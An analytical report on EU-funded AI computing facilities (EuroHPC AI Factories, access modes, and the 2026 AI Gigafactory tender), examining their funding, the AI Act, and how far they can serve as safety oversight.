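# Publicly funded AI testbeds and computing facilities as industrial policy and as safety oversight

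## What public AI facilities are and the two jobs asked of them

Public AI facilities are computing centres and test sites that governments fund, wholly or partly, and open to companies, researchers and public bodies that want to develop or test artificial intelligence. Some consist of a supercomputer and staff who help people use it. Others are places such as hospitals or farms where firms can try AI products under realistic conditions. The European Union has the most elaborate system. Most of its computing side belongs to the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the EU and participating countries pool money to buy supercomputers and share out time on them. By July 2026, EuroHPC had deployed 12 supercomputers and was overseeing 19 AI Factories and 13 AI Factory Antennas, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories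 Call* (2026). An AI Factory is an EU co-funded supercomputer suited to AI, with related data, training and support services. An Antenna has no such supercomputer and gives users in its country remote access to a Factory elsewhere. AI Gigafactories, which will be far larger and mostly privately financed, are still at the tender stage.

Governments created these facilities as industrial policy, because they want domestic firms, especially small ones, to build and adopt AI. The facilities' other job is safety oversight. Few sites have enough chips to train the most capable models. A government with a stake in such a site could in principle decide who can use it, see how much computing each user consumes, and test the models trained there.

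### Chips, training and the price of computing time

The model behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts little by little until the model's output fits the data. The arithmetic is simple, but there is an enormous amount of it, and an AI chip is a processor that does many of these calculations at once. The Council of the EU's *Boosting AI with supercomputers* explains that a supercomputer links thousands of processors that work in parallel. The links matter as much as the chips because the processors exchange results constantly during a large training run, so a thousand chips in separate offices could not do the same work.

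The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) divides the development and use of a model into stages. Training, in which the model learns from vast amounts of data, takes the most computing power at once. Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a particular task with a smaller dataset. Testing measures how well the model performs. Inference is running the model to produce answers, and its cost continues for as long as anyone uses the product. A machine-tool maker that wants an assistant for its repair manuals would usually take an existing model rather than train one from scratch, perhaps fine-tune it on its own documents, and then pay for inference every day.

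Facilities grant computing time in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour, so a thousand chips running for thirty days provide 720,000 GPU-hours. Because chips differ in speed, planners often convert capacity into H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

A document from the Council of the EU estimated that each Gigafactory would cost €3 billion to €5 billion and have more than 100,000 chips. That is roughly €30,000 to €50,000 per chip, including a share of the building and other equipment. At that rate, a cluster of 1,000 chips costs €30 million to €50 million, which is more than most start-ups or university departments could raise. A group that trains models for a few weeks a year would also leave the cluster idle the rest of the time. Renting from a cloud company removes the upfront cost, but small customers must then compete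 with much richer ones for the same chips. New supply comes slowly. The European Commission reports that permits for a European data centre often take more than 48 months, and that developers struggle to find suitable sites and enough electricity.

### The case for public money and the case against

The economic argument starts from the fact that a large computer is worth more to a region than to any one firm in it. Whoever builds it pays the whole bill, but others benefit too when engineers who learned on it change jobs and researchers publish models that anyone can use. Small users could together fill such a machine, but none could build it alone, and someone has to organise the pooling. Private investors may also hold back because they are unsure of demand. For the Gigafactories, public bodies therefore plan to act as anchor customers, large buyers whose advance commitments make a facility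 viable. EuroHPC JU, which promotes the scheme, expects this to unlock more than €20 billion of private investment.

Slow adoption is another part of the case. Only 13.5% of EU companies had adopted AI in 2024, according to the Action Plan. This figure is a weak argument for supercomputers that train large models, and it better supports spending on advice and trial sites. The plan's own example is a manufacturer that wants to forecast its energy consumption and may first need to train its staff. Such a company gains little from access to 25,000 chips.

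European users rely heavily on data centres that other regions host and control, and the European Commission treats too much of this dependence as a risk to economic security. A European facility would reduce that risk but not remove it, because the chips would still be American, as Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (The Next Web). If relations with the United States soured, chips already installed in Europe would keep working, whereas a service run by a foreign company might not, but replacements and upgrades would still depend on the US government. EuroHPC has a €240 million programme to develop European processors, which is less than a tenth of the lowest cost estimate for one Gigafactory.

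Critics of industrial policy usually object that governments choose badly, because officials spend other people's money and political bargaining can decide where it goes. The Gigafactory plans give some support to this worry. EuroHPC JU intends to support up to seven facilities and expects them to be in at least seven Member States, a spread that serves governments' interests at least as well as engineering needs. However, the January 2026 law on Gigafactories, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026), requires a panel of independent experts and an accredited financial institution to assess each bid. It also caps the EU's contribution at 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure. Participating countries must at least match that sum, and the private consortium covers the remainder and all the running costs. Investors would therefore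 lose a good deal of their own money on a poor project, and that risk is a stronger safeguard against bad choices than an expert panel.

Crowding out is a stronger objection. Small firms are to get the EU's share of Gigafactory time free for their own innovation work, and no commercial cloud company can undercut a price of zero. The Commission likens the Gigafactories to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, but unlike CERN, they would offer something many companies already sell. Whether free hours displace private supply depends on who uses them. A European cloud company loses a customer if a start-up that would have paid it uses free hours instead, but a start-up that could not otherwise have afforded to train a model is a new user and may later become a paying one.

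Under the 2026 law, the EU may commit in advance to buy computing time instead of paying for equipment. Some critics object to this guarantee. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes it as public money serving as guaranteed demand. The guarantee costs the public little if users come, because the computing time is worth having, but if they do not, taxpayers will have bought time on ageing chips. The funding is also less certain than the call's €30 billion value suggests. Stan counts only about €1 billion as committed, and EuroHPC JU says most of the public share will come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

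### From shared supercomputers to Gigafactories

EuroHPC dates from 2018. A Council Regulation of July 2021 set out its present mission, which is to build and maintain supercomputers in the EU and widen their use among public and private users. It mainly served science. In 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced that European start-ups would be able to train models on these machines. The Commission proposed an amendment to the regulation in January 2024, the Council adopted it on 17 June, and it entered into force on 9 July (EuroHPC JU, 2024). The amendment created the AI Factories and allowed EuroHPC to buy supercomputers dedicated to AI and upgrade older ones.

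In its AI Continent Action Plan of 9 April 2025, the Commission proposed up to five Gigafactories with more than 100,000 advanced chips each, in addition to the 13 AI Factories EuroHPC had already selected. The Commission invited informal expressions of interest at once and promised the official call for the last quarter of 2025. The invitation drew 76 responses covering 60 sites in 16 Member States, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* (2026).

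EuroHPC had no legal basis to support Gigafactories until January 2026, when the Council adopted Regulation 2026/150. The size requirement had been loosened by then. The regulation's preamble refers to at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI Factories have. The largest of those have up to 25,000, so the minimum is about 75,000. The preamble also describes the best AI Factories as capable of developing "mainly middle-range AI models". Oversight of the most advanced training runs would therefore have to happen largely at Gigafactories, none of which exists yet.

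EuroHPC opened the AI gigafactory tender on 30 July 2026, at least seven months later than planned, with bids due on 12 November. In October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the deadline had moved to 3 December after no bids had arrived. The lack of bids three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence of low interest, since bidders on projects of this size tend to submit late. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) later kept 3 December for one of the two lots and moved the other to 4 February 2027. The stated reason was to let Member States finish their budget procedures and commit their funds, which suggests that governments rather than investors caused the delay.

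### What oversight would consist of

Oversight of a computing facility can mean rules on who may use it, monitoring of what they do there, or evaluation of the models themselves. Each can easily exist without the others. For example, an operator can vet every applicant without knowing what they train, and a laboratory can test a model that someone else trained elsewhere.

Under the 2026 regulation, the EU's share of Gigafactory time goes to users who live or are based in a Member State or an associated country. Each Gigafactory must also have a Public Governance Body, made up of representatives of the Commission and the countries that fund the site. The consortium needs this body's prior approval for any access agreement with an entity from a third country that might raise concerns about the EU's strategic interests or security. These rules screen users by where they come from, so a European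 company with a reckless project would pass. Stricter screening would conflict with the industrial job, since the Action Plan promises start-ups fast access "with minimal administrative overhead".

The regulation requires EuroHPC's Governing Board to track how the EU's computing time is divided among types of user and to correct serious imbalances. The operator must submit an audit report and usage data by 31 January each year. These records help show whether small firms get their share, but detecting a dangerous training run would require knowing, while the job is running, how many chips it uses and what it is for. The usage data would also miss most of the machine's computing time, because the EU's share of hours is proportional to its financial contribution, which is capped at 17%. The hosting agreement for each site must provide for "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" by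 the EU to protect its interests and security, and negotiators could use that clause to include technical monitoring.

Evaluation is absent from the regulation. A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, or behaves harmfully. It requires computing time to run the model, access to it, and people who know what to look for. A public facility can readily supply the computing time, but the legal power to demand access to a model comes from a different law, the AI Act.

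### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and a lower level of high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and controlling safety components in transport. Most duties for high-risk systems have yet to apply. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the AI Omnibus, attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations in the Member States. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in general and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. General-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks,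 have separate rules. Their providers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, and providers of the most advanced models must also address systemic risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The AI Office, part of the Commission, has enforced these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office also handles AI systems whose provider made the underlying model and those integrated into very large online platforms or search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor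 handles systems that EU institutions use, and national authorities handle the rest. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight Member States had told the Commission of their contact point, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

These duties fall on the provider, the person or body that develops a model and places it on the market, and not on a computing centre merely because it owns the machine. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75* reproduces, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Start-ups are most likely to use a public supercomputer at that stage.

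## How AI Factories are funded, what they offer and who gets in

For now, such start-ups apply to the AI Factories. The first seven, in Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Spain and Sweden, started in April 2025, according to Stöhr's *AI Factory user journey*. EuroHPC JU has selected more since then and reports that it oversees 19 Factories in 16 countries in 2026. The 2024 amendment allows EuroHPC to appoint an existing supercomputing centre as a Factory if the centre can show that it has enough computing power to train large general-purpose models.

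A Factory can open well before its new computer arrives. In April 2025 EuroHPC gave AI Factory users access to supercomputers it already had, such as Leonardo in Italy and LUMI in Finland. It plans to add 15 machines designed for AI and upgrade another, and expects this to raise Europe's AI computing capacity fivefold. Stöhr expected new machines in the middle or at the end of 2026, but some will come later. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* lists two decisions on these machines: the choice of supplier for LUMI-AI, the new Finnish one, published at the end of August 2026, and the board's approval to start the tender for PIAST, the Polish one, published in November.

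### Who pays for what

The EU planned to spend most of its share of AI Factory funding on hardware rather than advice. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking Launches AI Factories Calls to Boost European Leadership* (2024), it would spend up to €800 million on new or upgraded supercomputers, normally with a limit of €200 million each. It set aside up to €180 million more for running the Factories and for experimental computing platforms. A single Factory could receive at most €15 million of this second sum over three years, or about €5 million a year, for staff and services.

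The host country pays the rest, often together with partner countries. National contributions match the EU's across EuroHPC as a whole, though the split can differ from site to site. With an equal split, a country whose machine received the full €200 million from the EU would have to raise about the same amount.

In return, the host side keeps a large share of the computing time. EuroHPC controls 35% of the time on its smaller supercomputers and up to 50% on the larger ones, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, which describes the machines that predate the AI Factories. National authorities distribute the rest under their own rules. In Austria, for example, the national funding agencies set the eligibility criteria and users apply through a national platform. EuroHPC's access rules therefore cover at most half of the computing time on any of these machines, so anyone who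 wanted to use access conditions as a safety measure would also have to persuade the host countries.

An Antenna costs a country much less than a Factory because the country doesn't have to buy a supercomputer. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Factories Antennas call* (2025) explains that the Antenna signs a memorandum of understanding with a Factory, setting out how the two will work together. Britain chose the Antenna option. In *Apply to become an AI Factory Antenna* (2025), the British government asked potential hosts what money or in-kind resources they could contribute, and told them that EuroHPC's governing board would decide on match funding.

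EuroHPC JU's *High-Performance Computing* (2026) gives two funding totals. The 19 AI Factories and 13 Antennas have mobilised €2.6 billion, while all investment in EU supercomputing infrastructure and AI Factories from 2021 to 2027 comes to €10 billion. The larger total includes the Factories, so adding the two would count them twice. It also includes machines that EuroHPC bought for science before AI Factories existed. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025), a presentation from June 2025, gave the same €10 billion figure when there were only 13 Factories, before six more joined. EuroHPC's budget also makes the larger total plausible, since three EU programmes provide about €4.1 billion and matching national money brings that to roughly €8.2 billion.

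Only part of the smaller total, €2.6 billion, is EU money. The calls of September 2024 offered at most €980 million from the EU budget, so unless the EU later added much more, most of the total comes from elsewhere, presumably from national budgets. "Mobilised" also covers money that governments have committed but not yet spent. The whole network of Factories and Antennas costs less than the lowest estimate for a single Gigafactory, €3 billion.

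### Inside one Factory

The think tank interface describes the Factories as a "structured and subsidized entry point" to computing for researchers and small firms. Twelve organisations run AI Factory Austria, for example. Most are universities and research institutes, but they also include a start-up incubator and a data centre for satellite observations. Stöhr, who coordinates the Factory, described its planned services in spring 2025.

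Under the plan, users get access to the national systems MUSICA and VSC and to IT4LIA, an AI supercomputer in Italy. Staff at a service centre help users choose and run AI software, store and organise their data, and manage a model from its first training to later updates. The Factory also plans training courses and shared office space. Staff can refer companies with other needs to other publicly funded bodies, such as the European Digital Innovation Hubs, which advise firms on digital technology.

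A company may come to the Factory to train a model, to speed up training that takes too long on its own hardware, or to run a hyperparameter scan, which means training many versions of a model with different settings to find out which works best. The staff first check that the company is eligible and the project is feasible. They then introduce the company to the usual ways of working on a supercomputer, train its employees if necessary, and support the project while it runs. Stöhr's presentation lists "vast cost savings" among the outcomes, but these were only hoped for, since the Factory had not yet started hiring.

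A start-up with plenty of computing time may still lack data that it can lawfully use. For example, to train a model to find fractures in X-ray images, it needs images from hospitals, each of which stores them differently, and the images come with patients' names and medical histories. EuroHPC plans to address this problem with Data Labs, which connect AI developers with the holders of data. The first will be pilots inside AI Factories, and the EU also envisages separate ones for particular sectors, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories*. The labs' priority fields include healthcare, manufacturing, public administration, cybersecurity and climate modelling.

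*Cooperation of Artificial Intelligence Factories and Factories Antennas*, a call text in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists what each Data Lab should offer. In the X-ray case, the lab would help the start-up find suitable collections, convert them to a common format and remove faulty records. If some kinds of fracture were too rare in the collections, it could also generate synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. To protect privacy, the lab could pseudonymise the images, replacing names with codes that someone holding the key can reverse, or anonymise them so that nobody can trace them to a patient. It could also let the start-up work on the data in a secure environment without taking a copy.

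The same service includes legal help, mainly advice on using and sharing data lawfully, with wider guidance on data governance and compliance with EU legislation. For a small medical company this may be worth more than the chips, because it can rent chips from a cloud provider, but cloud providers do not usually negotiate with hospitals for their customers.

### Three ways in for companies

Companies apply to EuroHPC for part of the EU's share of computing time. The industrial track may use up to 30% of that share, which is 15% of a supercomputer's total time if EuroHPC controls half of the machine and about 10% if it controls 35%. Small and medium-sized AI companies, including start-ups, pay nothing if they use the time for innovation. Larger companies can pay per use, according to the Finnish supercomputing centre LUMI's page *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*.

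An applicant must be located in a Member State or in a country associated with Horizon 2020, Horizon Europe or Digital Europe. For the oldest machines, which the EU acquired before 2020, EuroHPC JU lists 44 eligible countries and territories, among them Israel, Tunisia, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Fewer countries are eligible for the newer machines, because association with Horizon 2020 alone is not enough. EuroHPC's summary of the rules contains no condition about who owns an applicant company.

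The smallest of the three access modes is Playground, for start-ups, small firms and newcomers to supercomputing. The X-ray start-up would begin here, to find out whether its code runs on the machine. It would choose one supercomputer and submit a brief application explaining why its project fits the call. There is no deadline or competition. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) describes an eligibility check and a technical assessment, which are done in the order applications arrive and take at most two working days in total. According to Stöhr, EuroHPC checks eligibility itself. A successful applicant gets a small allocation for one, two or three months, and the Factory that hosts the machine helps it get started.

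Once the code works, the start-up may want to fine-tune an existing model on its X-ray images. Fast Lane, the next mode up, is for small firms and start-ups that already know how to use a supercomputer and need up to 50,000 GPU-hours. That is enough to run about 70 chips for a month, or 23 chips for the full three months allowed. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* promises approval within four working days. Applications again go through in order of arrival, each for a single machine, and the Factory provides expert support. EuroHPC's description of the access policy mentions a panel of experts only for the largest mode, so Fast Lane applicants do not have to convince outside reviewers that their idea is good.

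For more than 50,000 GPU-hours, the start-up needs Large Scale access. It has to show that its project is innovative, that the expected gain is high, and that it needs and can use that much computing time. Applications close twice a month. EuroHPC's peer-review office then organises a technical evaluation and an expert review, and successful applicants get access within ten working days of the closing date. The allocation lasts three, six or twelve months. These terms come from *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*, a copy of the call in the grant directory Granted. A company that just misses a closing date usually waits about four weeks for access. In 2026 there was no closing date between 31 July and 15 September, so a company that applied at the start of August could have waited two months.

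EuroHPC published fuller terms for the mode that preceded these three, and they give a good idea of how such a review works. Under the rules in EuroHPC JU (2024), the office first checked the paperwork, and the centre that ran the supercomputer judged whether the project was technically feasible there. Two independent experts then scored it from 0 to 5 on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on the quality of the work plan. A project needed at least 3 on each criterion and at least 10 in total. Projects that met these thresholds received computing time on a first-come, first-served basis until it ran out, and any time left over was not given to the others.

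Winners of challenge awards from the EIC Accelerator, an EU funding scheme for start-ups, skip the evaluation and have priority, presumably because an EU body has already examined them. But that examination was about whether they deserved funding, and a company's plans for a model may change between a grant application and a training run.

Even Large Scale access is modest by the standards of the biggest AI companies. On MareNostrum 5, in Spain, projects can use at most 339,000 GPU-hours a month, equivalent to running about 470 GPUs continuously. The nominal ceiling for one proposal is 4.6 million GPU-hours, but using them all would take nearly 14 months at the monthly limit, and no allocation lasts longer than 12. A start-up could train a respectable specialised model with that much computing time, but not one of the most capable general-purpose models.

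Quick approval helps only if a machine has free time. The Large Scale call carried a notice that MareNostrum and LUMI's AI chips were unavailable for new allocations because of "exceptionally high demand". Scientists and national users share the same computers, so the notice does not show how much of the demand came from small firms, but it suggests that capacity limits applicants more than paperwork does. Moving between machines has been easier since April 2026. EuroHPC JU's *First release of the EuroHPC Federation Platform to streamline access* (2026) announced a single sign-in point for several of them.

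### The separate route for science

Researchers apply through another call, AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects, which may use up to 25% of EuroHPC's computing time. It is open to universities, research institutes and public authorities. Companies can use it only if they are taking part in an EU-funded research project, for example under Horizon Europe. The X-ray start-up could therefore qualify as a partner in an EU-funded hospital study, but otherwise would have to use the industrial modes.

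Every ordinary application to EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) goes through technical and expert review, however small it is. The criteria are excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation, the same as in the 2024 scheme for companies. Deadlines fall roughly every two months, and access follows within a month of each. Allocations last six months according to the call page, but twelve according to EuroHPC's slides from March 2026. As on the industrial side, some projects have a shortcut. Those that already have EU research funding pass without further evaluation and get priority.

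A scientist who wants a few thousand GPU-hours faces more scrutiny than a start-up that wants 50,000. This makes sense if review is meant to share scarce computing time fairly among good projects, since companies work to shorter deadlines and can go elsewhere. It would be hard to justify as a safety measure, because a company is more likely than a university to turn a model into a product. Both scientists and start-ups get an answer faster than applicants in traditional supercomputing, where review takes four months for large projects and six for the largest.

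### Conditions on ethics, security and the AI Act

EuroHPC's call pages for its access modes include no step for assessing whether a model could be dangerous, how well the user will protect it from theft, or whether the project complies with the AI Act. Playground applicants undergo eligibility and technical checks. Large Scale reviewers consider merit, need and capacity. The science call has a stated focus on "ethical Artificial Intelligence", but ethics is not one of its three criteria. Further conditions may apply, since EuroHPC refers applicants to its Access Policy and the calls' Terms of Reference, and participation conditions vary by call. An expert reviewer who noticed something alarming could also mark a project down under innovation and impact, though the description of that criterion does not include looking for risks.

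The only explicit restriction on use in the 2024 scheme was that applicants had to promise not to use the results for military purposes. The only penalty the 2024 call mentions for users is that failing to submit a final report could disqualify every member of the research group from future applications. EuroHPC's general list of commitments for AI Factory users does not include the pledge against military use, though individual calls may.

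Officials at first wanted to link computing time more closely to responsible AI. When the Commission opened the EU's supercomputers to AI companies in 2023, it also intended to persuade AI firms to endorse the AI Act's principles voluntarily before the law took effect, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission opens access to supercomputers to accelerate AI development*.

The Frontier AI Grand Challenge is an EU competition to train a European model with at least 400 billion parameters. Entrants must commit to complying with the AI Act, and to European values and open science, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*. Companies must also be under EU control, which is stricter than the location test for ordinary users. The single winner receives up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year.

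EuroHPC can reasonably ask more of this winner than of a company testing its code in Playground. A few chips for a few weeks pose little danger, and anyone could rent them from a cloud provider without answering ethics questions. The case for attaching a condition to access is stronger for Large Scale users, who can receive millions of GPU-hours. The AI Act's exemption for research and development leaves a gap while they train, which an access agreement could fill because it binds the user from the first day of training. EuroHPC could require users to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. This would mean extra work for start-ups, and one that disliked the condition could move to a commercial cloud.

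### What users owe, and how EuroHPC plans to compare the Factories

Users get the computing time free of charge. In return, they must acknowledge EuroHPC in publications that draw on the work, contribute to events where it presents results, and submit a report when the allocation ends. Under the 2024 rules, the report was due within three months and had to cover the results and the user's experience of the machine. EuroHPC could publish it a year after the allocation ended, together with the names and affiliations of the team. Large Scale users must now also submit a progress report while the project is running.

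These duties suit a scheme that grew out of science, where publication is the normal return for public money. They suit companies less well, since a start-up may not want to publish anything about its model. Stylianou, in slides on access to the EuroHPC supercomputers, notes that users had to use their time mainly for research and innovation, with an exception for small firms and start-ups. The reports are of limited use for oversight because users write them. A company could train something other than what it had described and leave this out of its report, and EuroHPC would need the machine's records to find out.

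Reports from separate projects also do not describe the whole network, and the Factories have not all offered the same services. In April 2026 EuroHPC invited consortia to bid for a three-year project to coordinate them. The call set a deadline of 23 June and an indicative budget of €25 million, including up to €12.5 million from the EU (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The winning consortium must draw up common standards of service, so that a company gets similar treatment in Vienna and in Barcelona, and compile a directory of everything the Factories and Antennas offer. It must also help them share training materials and support projects that use more than one site.

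Part of the money is for data. The consortium should link the Data Labs through Simpl, open-source software for exchanging data between organisations, so that a developer working with one Factory can find and use datasets held at another. It should also build a European service that crawls the open web for text, images, audio and video covering all EU languages. AI developers could then train models on this material without depending on collections from outside Europe.

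In the call, EuroHPC also asks the consortium to identify and collect common quantitative and qualitative indicators to measure the Factories' effect on Europe's AI and supercomputing sectors, but it leaves the choice of indicators to the bidders. If the consortium counts users and GPU-hours, a Factory could score well by giving free time to firms that would otherwise have paid for it. It would be more informative to record whether a company put its model into use, or whether it could have trained one without help. Those data would be harder to collect, because someone would have to contact the companies again after their allocations ended. The first Factories had been open for about a year when EuroHPC issued the call, so data on their early users will be difficult to reconstruct.

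## How the AI Gigafactory tender works

EuroHPC helps pay for the supercomputer at an AI Factory and controls part of its computing time in return. Under the AI Gigafactory tender, which opened on 30 July 2026, public bodies instead promise to buy computing time from consortia and do not buy the chips. The consortia must finance, build and run the sites themselves.

### A promise to buy computing time

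Open Future notes that the tender uses one of the two kinds of support the 2026 regulation allows, the guaranteed purchase of computing time. According to EuroHPC JU's tender specifications, EuroHPC acts for the EU and the participating countries and will sign one framework contract of six and a half years with each winning consortium. Further contracts under each framework contract will set the budget and services for each phase of the project.

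After signing, a consortium has up to 18 months to get its first chips running. Public payments begin only after the site passes a technical audit and opens, and they continue for five years at a price both sides fix in advance. A consortium that signed in April 2027 would have to open by October 2028 and would receive its last payment for the first phase in 2033 at the latest.

The consortium pays for everything until the site opens. The promise still helps it to build, because banks are more willing to lend to a company that already has governments as customers for five years. The main risk for the public side is overpaying, since computing time tends to get cheaper as better chips arrive and a price set in 2027 may look expensive by 2032. If a site expands, the price for a given amount of computing performance can't exceed the one in the original bid, but this cap doesn't fall with market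 prices. EuroHPC also expects a large discount in exchange for its long commitment.

EuroHPC scores the bids on technical quality, expected impact, financial feasibility, scale and price. It then offers contracts to the highest-ranked consortia until the budget runs out.

### Two sizes of site and two phases

The tender has two lots, each with its own competition. Lot 1 is for four medium-sized sites and Lot 2 is for three large ones. Every site opens at a fraction of its final size and expands later.

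| | Minimum size in H100-equivalents | EU money per site | Computing equipment needed to receive the full EU sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium site, phase 1 | 25,000 | €100 million | €0.59 billion |
| Medium site, phase 2 | 75,000 | up to €400 million more | €2.35 billion more |
| Large site, phase 1 | 40,000 | €200 million | €1.18 billion |
| Large site, phase 2 | 100,000 | up to €800 million more | €4.71 billion more |

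Several countries can share the national contribution that must match the EU's money. For the first phase of a large site, one could pay €120 million and another €80 million. If they spend more than the EU, its state aid rules apply to the excess.

Only the phase 1 funding is firm, at €1 billion from the EU for all seven sites combined. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget and on the creation of a successor to EuroHPC. Once that money is available, a consortium has up to 12 months to expand.

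The first phase is small compared with the whole plan. EuroHPC estimates that JUPITER, the German supercomputer at the most powerful existing AI Factory, has about 24,000 H100-equivalents. A medium Gigafactory would therefore open at about JUPITER's size, and a large one at about 1.7 times that. Neither would reach the regulation's minimum size until phase 2. Bidders must submit a binding roadmap to full size, but the public contribution to that expansion is only an estimate. If the next budget left out that contribution, Europe might end up with seven more machines about as large as JUPITER or somewhat larger, which are suitable mainly for middle-range models, according to the regulation's preamble.

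EuroHPC favours bids with the newest chips. If one new chip did the work of four H100s, a medium site could open with 6,250 new chips. Expansion would also require far more electricity. For a medium site, EuroHPC suggests 15 to 30 megawatts in phase 1 and normally requires at least 120 megawatts in phase 2. For a large site, the figures are 20 to 50 megawatts in phase 1 and at least 150 megawatts in phase 2.

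A consortium may spread its Gigafactory over several countries, with one site in each. At least one site must eventually reach 75,000 H100-equivalents. Smaller sites must have very fast fibre links to the main one and serve an essential function, such as backup or specialised processing. EuroHPC divides its money among the sites in proportion to their number of chips. If a large project opened with 40,000 chips in one country and 10,000 comparable ones in another, the first site would receive four-fifths of the EU's €200 million.

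### What the 17% cap does to the headline sums

The EU's contribution is capped at 17% of spending on computing equipment, not counting the building, utilities, site preparation or running costs. For a large site to receive the full €1 billion, the consortium would have to spend about €5.9 billion on computing equipment (€1 billion divided by 0.17).

EuroHPC estimates the total investment in a Gigafactory at €4 billion to €5 billion or more. A €5 billion site could receive at most €850 million from the EU, and only if all of it were spent on computing equipment. If the building and its power supply took a fifth, leaving €4 billion for equipment, the EU's maximum contribution would fall to €680 million.

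The first-phase sums are realistic. A large site must buy €1.18 billion of equipment to receive its €200 million, or about €29,000 for each of its 40,000 H100-equivalents. The second-phase sums look too high for a site of minimum size. To receive the further €800 million, the consortium would have to spend €4.71 billion while adding only 60,000 H100-equivalents, or about €78,000 for each. Newer chips usually deliver more computing for the money, so the cost per H100-equivalent should fall. A consortium could reach the full amount by building far beyond the minimum, or perhaps by also replacing its first chips, if EuroHPC counts replacements.

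The Council document's low estimate of €3 billion for 100,000 chips gives a rough idea of what the EU might pay. At that rate of €30,000 for each H100-equivalent, a large site of minimum size would qualify for about €510 million and a medium one for about €380 million. Seven such sites would cost the EU about €3 billion rather than the €5 billion in the tender, and the matching national contributions could fall by the same amount. The EU could pay even less for sites of this size, because the €30,000 includes a share of the buildings. It would pay more for larger sites, up to the fixed maximum for each lot.

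### What public bodies get for their money

If the EU and the participating countries each pay the full 17%, together they will spend about a third of the cost of the equipment. This will buy them much less than a third of the site's computing time, because the hourly price also has to cover electricity, staff, the building and a profit. Over five years, 40,000 H100-equivalents can supply about 1.75 billion hours. At an illustrative price of €2 an hour, the €400 million of public money for the first phase of a large site would buy 200 million hours, or 11% of the total, and the consortium would have to sell the other 89% to other customers.

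EuroHPC is buying services rather than bare chips, and it divides them into three layers. Layer 1 gives expert users direct access to the hardware, with software that assigns their jobs to the chips. Layer 2 adds a ready-made environment for developing models, so the X-ray start-up could fine-tune its model without setting up and maintaining the underlying system. Layer 3 provides ready-to-use models for tasks such as translation or document analysis, along with tools for checking compliance with the AI Act. The machine-tool maker that wants an assistant for its repair manuals might need only Layer 3.

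In the first contract with a medium site, half the public time goes to Layer 2, including any Layer 1 use, and half to Layer 3. At a large site, Layer 2 gets 60% and Layer 3 gets 40%. EuroHPC can adjust these shares slightly at the start and choose a new mix in later contracts. Layer 1 time costs the same as Layer 2 time, so the public pays no less when expert users bring their own software.

With this mix, 40% to 50% of the computing time that public bodies initially buy will go to ready-made AI services. That is a sensible response to slow adoption, since most companies and public offices will use models rather than train them, but it does little to justify such large sites. A town hall that translates its letters with a Layer 3 service doesn't need 75,000 chips in one place, and many smaller data centres could do the same work.

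The argument for concentrating the chips is that very large training runs need them in one place. When public bodies need a single block of chips for such a run, the consortium is only required to provide it "on a best-efforts basis". Whether a European laboratory could use most of a site for three months would therefore depend on how much of it commercial customers had already booked.

### European control and the exemption for anchor customers

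Every bid must name a coordinator to lead the project, which must be an EU company or public host under European control. When EuroHPC judges control, it considers majority ownership, veto rights, board membership, and commercial or financial ties that give an outsider decisive influence. The entity that hosts and operates the site must be established in a Member State. The rules for other partners are looser, and companies from any OECD country, including the United States, can take part.

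Data from the site's core operations, including system logs, must stay in the EU and under the jurisdiction of a Member State. The consortium must also protect the site from foreign laws that apply across borders. US law, for example, lets authorities order an American company to hand over data it stores in Europe. Qualified staff of the coordinator or the host must run the critical systems from inside the EU.

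To be eligible, a bid must meet conditions on where the site is and who controls the coordinator. EuroHPC considers the arrangements for data, operations and software when it scores the bids. It allows more time for the move to European technology. It expects each site to run on European-controlled software by the fourth year of operation, so public bodies could pay for three years or more before that software is in place. It encourages bidders to introduce European chips by phase 2 but doesn't require them to.

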